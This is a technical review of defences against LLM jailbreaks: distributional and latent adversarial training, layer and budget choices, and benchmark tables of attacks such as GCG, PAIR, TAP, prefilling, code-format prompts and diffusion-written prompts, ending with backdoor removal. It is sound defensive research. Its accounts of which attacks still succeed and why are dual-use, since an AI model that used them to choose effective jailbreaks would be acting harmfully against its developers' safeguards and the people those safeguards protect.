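Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewrites, such as a request in the past tense or in another language, because prompts are missing from the training data. They distinguish two sources of error. The inner adversary may fail to find the worst perturbation of a prompt, and the dataset may lack prompts that people will write. Training minimizes the empirical robust risk, the average worst-case loss over a fixed dataset. They say it should minimize the population robust risk, the same average over all prompts that lead to harmful answers. They call the difference between these risks the distribution gap.

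Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), creates new prompts by working backwards from harmful answers:

1. The program takes 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test collection, each with an answer that complies. It keeps the answer fixed.
2. A diffusion language model, LLaDA-8B, writes 1,000 prompts that could have led to that answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily produce a prompt to fit an existing answer. A diffusion model fills in blanks anywhere in a text, which makes this straightforward.
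3. The program gives each prompt to the model that it will train, scores the replies with StrongREJECT, and keeps the 16 prompts that work best. This leaves 1,600 prompts in all.
4. Training then proceeds as usual. An adversary perturbs the embeddings of each prompt, and a KL penalty on ordinary conversations limits the side effects.

Prompts written this way for Llama-3-8B also worked on other models much more often than GCG suffixes did. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts exploit something in ordinary language rather than a quirk of one network. The prompts were also more varied than those from two other attacks.

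The paper sets the radius to ten million, which is effectively no limit, and controls the adversary through the number of search steps instead. In practice, the number and size of the steps bound the perturbation. If the search uses signed steps, as Xhonneux and colleagues' does, each step moves every coordinate by 0.1, so the 20 steps used for Llama can move a coordinate by at most 2. In 4,096 dimensions, that still allows each token's perturbation to reach a length of 128.

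Hu and colleagues tested the new prompts and the perturbations separately and together. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N tries 1,000 scrambled versions of a request, and the diffusion attack tries 1,024 prompts written by the same method as the training prompts. The last column gives compliance on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals.

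| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any of five attacks | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Perturbations only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| New prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Perturbations alone gave almost no protection against the diffusion prompts, and new prompts alone gave little against scrambled requests. Using both cut the share of requests that at least one attack could break from 88% to 36%. The combination was slightly weaker than perturbations alone against GCG, and than new prompts alone against diffusion prompts, but no single attack broke more than a third of the requests.

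On Qwen2.5-14B, the share that at least one attack could break fell from 93% with perturbations alone to 18% with both. This comparison is less controlled because DAT used 40 search steps and the baseline used 20, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger search. XSTest compliance also fell, from 54% to 46%.

The diffusion attack is the hardest test in the table, but it also most resembles DAT's training data. DAT has therefore been shown to narrow only the gap to prompts that LLaDA writes. Hu and colleagues motivate the method with past-tense and translated requests, but neither is among the five attacks they test.

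### Does better coverage guarantee robustness?

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. Suppose the worst-case loss on every prompt lies between $-M$ and $M$. For each harmful answer, compare the prompts that really lead to it with those the generator writes, and let $\eta$ be the average total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Then

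$$|\mathcal R_{\text{population}}-\mathcal R_{\text{generator}}|\ \le\ 2M\eta$$

Two averages of numbers between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most $2M$, so the bound is useful only if $\eta$ is well below 1. But step 3 keeps only the best 16 of 1,000 prompts. Discarding the other 98.4% alone puts the distance between the filtered and unfiltered prompts at about 0.98, so even with a perfect generator, the theorem would guarantee almost nothing about the prompts that DAT trains on.

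Filtering nonetheless helped. At equal compliance, a model trained on the 16 best prompts for each behaviour resisted the diffusion attack on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 worst. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%, still more than the 16 worst. This is easier to explain with robust optimization than with the theorem, because the theorem concerns average prompts, whereas selecting the most damaging ones moves training towards the worst case.

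Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from one to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed near 40%. The main experiment also used the 16 best prompts, but reported a 32% attack success rate and 46% compliance, so differences of ten points between runs can come from other settings.

A developer without a diffusion model can apply the same principle with any source of prompts that vary in style and work on the current model. The harmless data should contain the same styles, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse the styles themselves.

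### Perturbing only the embeddings

DAT takes its adversary from Xhonneux and colleagues, who perturb only the embeddings. Fu and Wang analyse this kind of training theoretically. The adversary perturbs each prompt token within its own ball, whose radius is between 5% and 10% of the average embedding norm, and searches for ten steps. Building one attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and a weight update on Mistral-7B took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2.

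When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with one of their losses but without the attacks, the model became no more robust. They also found that a model's loss under embedding attacks predicts its loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. This is encouraging evidence that developers can test with embedding attacks, which take less compute than GCG, but it is limited because the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation over only four models.

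Robustness to embedding perturbations does not imply robustness deeper in the network. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* showed this for image classifiers, and a linear approximation explains it. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of a deeper layer's activations with respect to the embeddings. A small perturbation $\delta$ of the embeddings changes those activations by about $J\delta$, so a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the embeddings becomes approximately an ellipsoid at that layer. If $v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, the first-order penalty is $\varepsilon\|J^\top v\|_2$.

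The choice of layer also affects the shape of the perturbation set. Suppose the lower layers multiply one coordinate by 3 and another by 0.1. A ball of radius 1 at the embeddings then becomes an ellipse with half-widths of 3 and 0.1 at the deeper layer. If the harmful direction is the second coordinate, an adversary that perturbs the embeddings can move only 0.1 along it, while one that perturbs the deeper layer with the same radius can move 1.

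### Which single layer works best?

Casper and colleagues tried the attack at different layers of DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer model that they trained to detect descriptions of injuries. They set the radius to a fixed proportion of the activation norm, which makes the layers comparable, and averaged three training runs per layer. Attacking most of the early layers gave fairly good results on both ordinary text and human-written adversarial examples, and layer 3 gave the best. For Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, they chose layer 4, which is also an eighth of the way up.

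Perturbing an early layer has an advantage during training because more layers remain above it to cancel the change, whereas an attack at layer 28 of 32 leaves only four. Jermyn proposed leaving the last few layers unperturbed for this reason. But an attack on a later layer takes less computation to find, since the program can store the activations below it and rerun only the layers above. An attack halfway up takes about half the computation of one on the embeddings.

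Casper and colleagues' advice on early layers applies to transformers. In their image classifier, a ResNet-50, they attacked activations close to the output.

On the injury task, latent adversarial training improved the trade-off between ordinary and adversarial performance by only 1.1% more than embedding attacks did, measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Some of that 1.1% may come from choosing the best of many noisy results, because Casper and colleagues picked the layer that performed best, while embedding attacks have only one possible position. They also describe latent adversarial training as sensitive to the choice of layer and harder to configure than embedding attacks.

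They also found that perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing queries, keys or values, the vectors attention uses to compute what to pass between tokens. Scaling each coordinate's perturbation by that coordinate's standard deviation made no clear difference. This scaling is a simpler version of whitening that ignores correlations between coordinates, so the result doesn't settle whether full whitening would help.

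### Several layers, and a budget for each

Sheshadri and colleagues tried various combinations of layers and usually got better results from perturbing several than from perturbing one. They settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers: 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks, and 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors. They report this as a rule of thumb from their experiments and give no table of the alternatives. One backward pass produces the gradients for every attacked layer, so extra layers add little computation. By their count, training with both embedding and latent attacks took no more passes than training with embedding attacks alone.

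Each layer in their method has a separate budget. With a radius of 6 at each of four layers, the combined perturbation can have a length of

$$\sqrt{6^2+6^2+6^2+6^2}=12$$

A developer could instead set one joint budget and let the adversary divide it. Let $v_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a change at layer $l$. By the same reasoning as for a single layer, the two first-order penalties are

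$$\text{separate: }\ \sum_l\varepsilon_l\|v_l\|_2\qquad\qquad\text{joint: }\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_l\|v_l\|_2^2}$$

The table shows the difference when the gradients at the four layers have lengths 4, 2, 2 and 1.

| Budget | Worst change at each layer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, radius 6 | 4.8, 2.4, 2.4, 1.2 | 30 |
| Separate, radius 6 each | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 54 |
| Joint, radius 12 | 9.6, 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 | 60 |

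With separate budgets, the adversary uses the full budget for every layer, even where the model is least sensitive. This resembles Soyster's box, in which every coefficient takes its worst value at once. With a joint budget, the adversary concentrates on the most sensitive layers and could use the whole budget on one of them. A joint radius of 12 therefore allows a change of 12 at a single layer, twice what the separate budgets allow.

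Separate budgets can move the activations by more than 12. Changes in the residual stream carry forward, so if all four point the same way and the layers in between pass them on unaltered, the activation at layer 30 moves by 24. The penalty formula gives the same figure, because all four gradients are then equal and the separate penalty is 24 times the length of one gradient.

A developer who moves from one layer to four should therefore lower the radius at each. Dividing it by 2 keeps the combined length the same, and dividing it by 4 keeps the total movement the same in the extreme case. If the radius stays the same, the four-layer adversary is stronger, so a comparison with one layer partly measures adversary strength. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the radius in every experiment, which reduces this problem. None of these papers compares separate budgets with a joint one.

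### Looking for fragile layers

Choosing evenly spaced layers doesn't account for differences between models. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, instead measure which layers are easiest to disrupt. They take 100 harmful requests and, for one layer at a time, add a random vector to the activation before the model generates each token. They use another model to classify whether the answer has become unsafe. A layer is fragile if perturbing it often makes the answer unsafe.

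The method shifts and scales the random vector so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the activation. Those two numbers determine a vector's length, so the perturbation is exactly as long as the activation and there is no radius to tune. These perturbations typically turn the activation by about 45 degrees and are much longer, relative to the activation, than Chen and colleagues', although the paper describes them as small.

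In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a random vector at the most fragile layer made 41% of the answers unsafe. For 96% of the requests, a random vector at one or more of the layers produced an unsafe answer. The 96% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it allows an attempt at each of 32 layers. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time.

Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 successful attacks on eight models and used 60% of them for training. Their defence, layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT), adds a random vector at the layer where an attack succeeded and trains the model to still give its original safe answer. After only 20 training steps, LAPT averages the new weights with the original ones, in proportions chosen so that accuracy on a test of common sense falls by no more than five points.

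| Model | Attack success at the most fragile layer | Most fragile layer | Accuracy on arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% → 28% | 9 → 7 | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% → 13% | 14 → 19 | 91% → 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 30% | 17 → 14 | 82% → 79% |

Success rates fell on all three models, though only slightly on the largest. The most fragile layer also changed in each of them, and in the three base models that Gu and colleagues tested. A developer who used this method for longer training would need to remeasure the layers, much as ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction. But neighbouring layers often had nearly equal success rates, so some of the changes in which layer was most fragile may be noise.

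These results do not establish that targeting fragile layers is better than choosing layers at random. The main comparison is between trained and untrained models, and the test uses the same kind of random perturbation as the training. Fragility to random vectors may also differ from fragility to jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues found that training against random perturbations generally protected models less well than training against a gradient search. Gu and colleagues' gradient attack raised the success rate at the most fragile layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 41% to 82%. One could keep Gu and colleagues' way of choosing layers but use the gradient attack both to measure fragility and to train the model.

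### Why perturb only the prompt?

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt tokens, because the search for a perturbation uses a harmful answer and the weight update uses a refusal. If the perturbation covered the answer too, a change fitted to the third word of "Sure, here is" would be applied to the third word of "I'm sorry, but". The two answers also usually differ in length.

Perturbing only the prompt tokens also matches most real attacks. An attacker limited to writing prompts can influence the answer's activations only through attention to the prompt. Perturbed prompt tokens affect the answer by the same route.

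This set excludes attackers who write the beginning of the answer or edit activations while the model is generating. Training can still protect against the first kind of attack. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that supplied the beginning of the answer succeeded 6.8% of the time after Sheshadri and colleagues' training, compared with 13.5% after refusal training alone. Chen and colleagues can perturb every token because their perturbations are chosen to cause large shifts in the activations, not to fit a harmful answer.

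If each token has its own budget, the maximum combined length of the perturbation grows with the square root of the number of tokens, as it does with layers. The adversary can therefore perturb a 100-token prompt twice as far as a 25-token prompt. A single budget for the whole prompt removes this difference but lets the adversary concentrate the whole perturbation on one token. If training prompts vary widely in length, developers should check that attacks still produce harmful answers on the short prompts and don't just produce gibberish on the long ones.

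### One perturbation for all prompts, or one for each?

Sheshadri and colleagues search for a new perturbation for every prompt. The alternative is one perturbation that has to work on all of them. Let $\ell_i(\delta)$ be the loss on prompt $i$, and let every prompt have the same perturbation set. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_i\,\ell_i(\delta)\ =\ \max_i\,\max_{\delta_i}\,\ell_i(\delta_i)$$

$$\max_{\delta}\,\sum_i\ell_i(\delta)\ \le\ \sum_i\,\max_{\delta_i}\,\ell_i(\delta_i)$$

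The first line holds because both sides equal the largest loss over all pairs of a prompt and a perturbation. The second holds because each $\ell_i(\delta)$ is at most its own maximum, so the sum is at most the sum of the maxima.

Choosing a separate perturbation for each prompt is equivalent to choosing one shared by all prompts if the developer requires every prompt to be safe under every allowed perturbation. An adversary limited to a shared perturbation needs to break only one prompt to violate this requirement, so it can choose the perturbation that works best on that prompt. However, training usually adds up the losses across prompts, so this adversary has to compromise between them.

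Suppose two prompts have the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4). With separate perturbations, the first-order penalty is $5\varepsilon+5\varepsilon=10\varepsilon$. With a shared perturbation, the penalty is only $6\varepsilon$, because the worst-case perturbation points along the sum of the gradients, (6, 0). The gap widens with more prompts. For 100 gradients of length 1 at right angles to one another, the penalties are $100\varepsilon$ with separate perturbations and $10\varepsilon$ with a shared one. Zhang and colleagues' reweighting would narrow the gap, because it brings the total closer to the loss on the worst prompt.

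In practice, a shared perturbation is usually weaker for another reason. Prompts differ in length, so the simplest shared perturbation adds the same vector at every token, whereas a separate perturbation for each prompt can add a different vector at each token.

A single perturbation that must work on many prompts is a weaker adversary than one fitted to each prompt, but it can be more useful. A perturbation fitted to one prompt may depend on quirks of that prompt's activations, while one that works on hundreds of prompts probably acts on a mechanism they share. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that such universal attacks might be easier to interpret and might better target the mechanisms behind bad behaviour, but they did not test this. Universal attacks are particularly attractive for backdoors, where one trigger causes the same behaviour on many different prompts.

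## Which jailbreaks does each kind of perturbation set protect against?

How well latent adversarial training protects a model depends on the type of attack. In some tests on Llama-3-8B, it stops nearly all GCG suffixes, but in Hu and colleagues' tests, prompts from a diffusion model still jailbroke the trained model on 94 of 100 harmful requests. Measured attack success rates also depend on which automatic grader scores the answers and how hard the attacker tries.

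### The first results, from 2024

Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B with six attacks: plain harmful requests, PAIR, prefilling (which supplies the beginning of the answer), AutoPrompt, GCG, and many-shot prompts combined with GCG. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B. The figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Before training | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
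|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against five of the six attacks. It made the model slightly more vulnerable to the sixth, PAIR, and only training with perturbations reduced PAIR's success. The experiment doesn't show how much perturbing the deeper layers contributed, because no Llama-3 model was trained against embedding attacks alone.

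On Llama-2-7B-chat, the main baseline was R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes. It protected better against GCG than training on embedding attacks did, but worse against PAIR and prefilling. GCG succeeded 0.7% of the time against R2D2 and 1.9% against embedding training, while PAIR succeeded 6.5% and 3.0% of the time and prefilling 7.3% and 4.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding latent attacks matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The reduction in passes through the model was larger, because a count of passes ignores how many the hardware can run in parallel.

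Llama-3-8B was much less robust to prefilling and GCG when trained with an untargeted adversary than with a targeted one, but its robustness to the other attacks was about the same or only slightly lower. Prefilling, GCG and the targeted adversary are all meant to make the model begin a compliant answer. An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, so the model may get little training in refusing when a compliant answer has become likely.

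### What counts as a successful attack?

The rates above come from the StrongREJECT grader. Sheshadri and colleagues also graded the attacks with the HarmBench grader, which counted far more of them as successful. These are the rates for the two models before training:

| Attack | Llama-2, StrongREJECT | Llama-2, HarmBench | Llama-3, StrongREJECT | Llama-3, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.7% | 39.0% | 8.9% | 54.0% |
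| Prefilling | 27.7% | 59.4% | 48.8% | 72.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 22.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 41.7% | 19.7% | 59.6% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 94.9% | 16.5% | 32.3% |

PAIR looks like a weak attack on Llama-3 with one grader but succeeds on more than half the requests with the other. The paper describes the overall trends as similar, but some comparisons between defences change with the grader. With StrongREJECT, PAIR succeeded less than half as often against embedding training as against R2D2. With HarmBench, the rates were nearly equal, at 17.7% for embedding training and 18.0% for R2D2.

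The lower figures may still be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues read answers themselves and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks StrongREJECT labelled successful had failed. Success rates from different graders therefore can't be ranked together, and a developer should read a sample of the answers before relying on either grader's rates.

### Adaptive attackers and a larger model

PAIR and a related attack, TAP, adjust their prompts based on the model's earlier answers. *MixAT* (2025) tests latent adversarial training against both on 40 harmful requests, using models that include Qwen2.5-14B, which is larger than any model in the 2024 experiments. The last column below counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeded on it.

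| Model and training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 67.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Embedding attacks | 70% | 47.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| LAT, released model | 20% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| LAT, retrained | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 82.5% | 75% | 70% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks | 72.5% | 62.5% | 5% | 92.5% |
| LAT, retrained | 42.5% | 30% | 27.5% | 75% |

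Training on embedding attacks protected well against GCG but hardly at all against rewritten requests. The retrained LAT models were weaker against GCG but much stronger against PAIR and TAP. On Qwen, the LAT model complied with 79% of XSTest's harmless prompts and the embedding-trained model with 52%, so the LAT models' advantage did not come from refusing more. Perturbing deeper layers may better imitate how rewrites change a request's meaning. But Hu and colleagues found no such advantage on Llama-3-8B, where PAIR succeeded 13% of the time after embedding training and 15% after LAT. Their embedding training used a different loss on harmless prompts and effectively no limit on the perturbation radius, so it may have been better tuned.

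The two LAT versions of Llama-3-8B differ because retraining with the public code did not reproduce the released model's robustness. The retrained model also refused fewer harmless prompts, so the two versions partly reflect different tradeoffs between robustness and unnecessary refusals. The tradeoff was worse on Zephyr-7B. With a KL penalty on harmless prompts, at least one attack still succeeded on 97.5% of requests. Replacing the penalty with plain fine-tuning lowered that to 52.5%, but the model's MMLU score dropped from 56% to 23%, about what guessing would give.

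After LAT, no single attack on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 75% of them. That total would have been 42.5% if the attacks had all succeeded on the same requests, and about 81% if they had succeeded independently. The attacks therefore mostly exploit different weaknesses, and fixing the weakness to PAIR would leave many of the others.

Training the 14B model took two and a quarter hours on one GPU, so training time is no obstacle at that size. The same tests included Qwen2.5-32B, but only with other defences. One of these was embedding training, after which 82.5% of requests were broken by at least one attack.

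PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3-8B was 9% in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, 30% in Hu and colleagues' and 67.5% in *MixAT*. The proportional reductions after LAT varied less, at 63%, 50% and, for the released model, 70%. For GCG, the reductions were 95%, 77% and 100%. In all three sets of tests, LAT protected better against optimized suffixes (GCG) than against rewrites (PAIR).

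### Perturbations around paraphrases

*MixAT* introduces a method that adds persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests to the training prompts. Training on paraphrases alone cut the success rate of paraphrase attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45% to 2.5%, but GCG still succeeded 52.5% of the time. Training on embedding attacks alone left the model more vulnerable to paraphrases (30%) than to GCG (7.5%).

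A developer can combine the two in different ways. Let $R(x)$ be the paraphrases of request $x$, and let $B(x,\varepsilon)$ be the ball around its embeddings. Training can alternate between them, which gives the union of the two sets, or it can perturb the paraphrases themselves, which gives their sum:

$$R(x)\cup B(x,\varepsilon)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

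Suppose one number describes a prompt, with the plain request at 0, a paraphrase at 20 and a radius of 6. The union covers −6 to 6, plus the single point 20. Perturbing the paraphrase covers 14 to 26, and the published method also perturbs the plain request in half of its batches. With perturbed paraphrases, the share of requests that at least one attack could break was 25% instead of 37.5% on Llama-3-8B, and 15% instead of 22.5% on Zephyr-7B. Protection was better on both models, but by only five and three requests respectively.

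Training on attacks against the current model also mattered. When the program generated all the attacks against the original Llama-3-8B before training, the 25% rose to 52.5%.

Hu and colleagues then tested a version of this method that also trains on GCG suffixes. In *MixAT*, at least one attack had succeeded on 15% of requests for Llama-3-8B and 5% for Qwen2.5-14B. In the new tests, these figures rose to 77% and 75%, almost entirely because of the diffusion prompts. No other attack succeeded on more than 5% of requests. The LAT model was also vulnerable mainly to diffusion prompts, which succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 9% for GCG and 0% for scrambled requests. A low rate for "any attack" covers only the attacks tested, and the same is true of DAT's 36% on Llama-3-8B.

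### Five methods against seven attacks

Chen and colleagues (2026) compare targeted LAT, ReFAT, Deep-Refusal, DAT and their own multi-direction method. Two of the attacks they test differ from the usual rewrites and suffixes. One translates requests into other languages, and the other, CodeChameleon, presents them as code. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores on Qwen2.5-7B, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 could mean full compliance with one request in five or slight compliance with all of them, so the scores are not success rates.

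| Attack | Before | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Deep-Refusal | DAT | Multi-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| AutoDAN | 38.8 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| GPTFuzz | 25.7 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| FewShot | 18.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Multilingual | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
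| CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 6.3 |

The four earlier methods do well against translated requests, although their perturbations were not designed for other languages. Across the three models, they reduced the multilingual score by 54–71% but the code score by only 12–19%. The multi-direction method reduced the code score by 63–73%.

TAP was the next hardest attack for most methods. DAT, which trains on the most varied prompts, came closest to the multi-direction method against TAP on all three models. This fits the evidence from paraphrases that protection against rewritten prompts depends partly on which prompts the developer trains on.

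The advantage of the multi-direction method also depends on the model. On Qwen and Mistral-7B, it had the lowest score for all seven attacks. On Llama-3-8B, its average was 4.2, compared with 6.3 for DAT, but nearly three-quarters of that gap comes from CodeChameleon, a code-based attack. Without CodeChameleon, the averages are 3.5 and 4.2. Targeted LAT and DAT also both did better than the multi-direction method on FewShot. A developer of a Llama model who doesn't expect code-based attacks would gain little robustness by switching from DAT.

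### Missing directions, missing prompts or a different objective?

Chen and colleagues attribute the result on code to the variety of their perturbations. Some of the learned directions make a model answer in code, so training against them may teach it to refuse in that setting. Their explanation implies that the earlier methods lack such directions.

A lack of code-like prompts in training is another possible explanation. DAT's weak result doesn't rule this out, because its varied prompts are still ordinary language. Models trained with the multi-direction method on plain requests still resisted code-based jailbreaks, so code-like prompts aren't necessary, but adding them to targeted LAT might work just as well.

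The multi-direction method also differs from targeted LAT in its objective, the tokens it perturbs and its treatment of harmless prompts, and any of these could have helped against code attacks. Chen and colleagues' ablation on Qwen doesn't show what helped, because it reports overall robustness rather than a score for each attack.

Before training, Mistral was far easier to jailbreak than Llama with most attacks, for example 74.7 against 3.0 on AutoDAN, but their scores on the code attack were similar, at 25.9 and 22.3. This suggests that a model's tendency to refuse makes little difference to the code attack, which may work at an earlier stage by keeping the model from recognizing the request as harmful. If so, removing the refusal direction from requests that the model does recognize as harmful would prepare it poorly for this attack. This could explain the results of ReFAT and Deep-Refusal,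 though nobody has tested it.

To separate the explanations, one could train eight versions of the same model, covering every combination of three choices:

- one direction or 64;
- plain requests only, or plain requests together with some written as code;
- an adversary that seeks a fixed harmful answer, or one that seeks a large shift.

To get 64 directions with a fixed answer, the program could run the search from 64 starting points and check that the resulting perturbations differ. The perturbation length, layer, tokens, treatment of harmless prompts and number of weight updates would stay the same throughout. The code attack in the test should use a different format from the code in training, so that the model can't simply memorize the format.

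| Explanation | What should lower the score on code |
|---|---|
| Missing directions | 64 directions, with plain requests and either objective |
| Missing prompts | Requests written as code, even with one direction |
| Different objective | The large-shift adversary, even with one direction and plain requests |

More than one row could be true, and the full set of eight would also show whether the choices help only in combination.

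An experiment that needs less compute would test Chen and colleagues' explanation. One could take the 512 directions in their ablation, remove all those that make the model answer in code, train on 64 of the rest, and compare the result with training on 64 that include them. If protection against CodeChameleon disappears without the code-like directions, they were responsible for it. If it remains, variety in general or the objective is a better explanation.

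### Comparison with sparse-autoencoder steering

Assogba and colleagues tested LAT and their own steering defence, which uses features from a sparse autoencoder, on 4,848 jailbreak prompts made with six wrappers and six rewriting methods. Safety is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, and usefulness is the average score for knowledge, instruction following and fluency. Each cell gives safety, then usefulness. Mild steering is the safest setting that lowers none of the three usefulness scores by more than ten points.

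| Model | Original | LAT | Mild steering | Steering without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

On Qwen, LAT was both safer and more useful than mild steering. On Llama it reached nearly perfect safety by damaging the model. Instruction following fell from 84.5 to 17.4, and fluency from 99.8 to 31.6. The fluency score comes from answers to harmful requests, and garbled answers also count as safe, so some of the measured safety reflects broken text rather than refusals. Steering did better than LAT on Llama at settings between the two in the table.

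Assogba and colleagues write that LAT has higher peak safety on the other three models. Their figures support this only for Gemma-2-9B, and by just 0.4 points, because steering without a limit reaches about 99 on every model. But steering that strong makes a model unusable, so the claim is more reasonable if it refers only to usable settings.

The shared radius of 6 disturbed Llama far more than Qwen because Llama's activations have much smaller norms. This fits the results, in which Llama lost 48 points of usefulness, while Qwen lost less than two but ended up the least safe. A radius scaled to each model's activations might have improved both.

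*MixAT* describes a way to adjust a trained model's robustness without retraining, which steering also allows. If training changes only a LoRA adapter, the developer can multiply the adapter's weights by a constant afterwards. On Zephyr-7B, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness. That test covered embedding training and the paraphrase method, but Assogba and colleagues' LAT models also use adapters, so scaling down the Llama adapter would be an easy experiment.

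The training data also differed, as the steering method learned from five of the six wrappers in the test, while LAT used about twice as much data of its own. A test with PAIR included steering but not LAT. PAIR was much stronger than the fixed attacks and reduced the original models' safety scores to between 17 and 22. Mild steering raised Llama's score only from 17 to 32, so the high scores in the table are weak evidence of how well either defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

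### Longer conversations

Each attempt counted in the rates above consists of one prompt and one answer, even when the attacker may try many prompts. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the harmful intent over a conversation and can adapt each message to the model's previous reply. The training methods compared here perturb activations around single requests. Their protection may extend to later turns, but the perturbation sets don't guarantee it.

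*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that published success rates for multi-turn attacks are hard to compare because the experiments use different requests, turn limits, model versions, graders and stopping rules. It recommends reporting the maximum number of turns, what the attacker can observe, whether the conversation restarts after each attempt, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

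The turn limit alone can greatly change the result. If each turn had an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful reply, an attacker would succeed 23% of the time in five turns and 64% in twenty. Repeated sampling has a similar effect on single prompts. *MixAT* reports results for ten answers per prompt from a trained Llama-3-8B at different temperatures, where a higher temperature makes answers more random. Raising the temperature hardly changed the average attack success rate, but made it more likely that at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

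### What adding a vector cannot imitate

Chen and colleagues believe all these methods, including their own, are limited because adding a vector to an activation explores only "local linear directions" around it, whereas real jailbreaks probably occupy a curved and more complicated region. They suggest using adversaries that combine perturbations in nonlinear ways or adapt them to each input.

The limit is clearest for a fixed list of vectors. Suppose that presenting a request as code moves one request's activation by (3, 0) and another's by (0, 3). The best single vector for both is (1.5, 1.5), which is 2.1 away from each. A targeted adversary with a radius of 3 can reach both because it searches separately for each request. Yet targeted LAT gave almost no protection against requests presented as code, perhaps because a search for perturbations that produce one particular harmful answer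 need not find the shifts that code causes.

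## Do these perturbations remove backdoors whose trigger is unknown?

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train on it directly. Latent adversarial training may still remove the backdoor if the inner adversary can change the activations as the trigger would.

### The coverage condition

Let $x\oplus t$ be the prompt $x$ with the trigger $t$ inserted. Training covers the trigger if the perturbation set contains a $\delta$ for which

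$$g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\ \approx\ g_\theta(f_\theta(x\oplus t))$$

meaning that the perturbed model gives about the same answer as the triggered one. The inner adversary must also find this perturbation, or another one that works through the same later layers.

The perturbed activations don't have to match those of the triggered prompt, and usually can't, because the triggered prompt has more tokens. A trigger at the end of a request also leaves the activations of the words before it unchanged, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens. Perturbing those activations can still imitate the trigger if the answer's tokens receive the same signal from them through attention as they would from the trigger.

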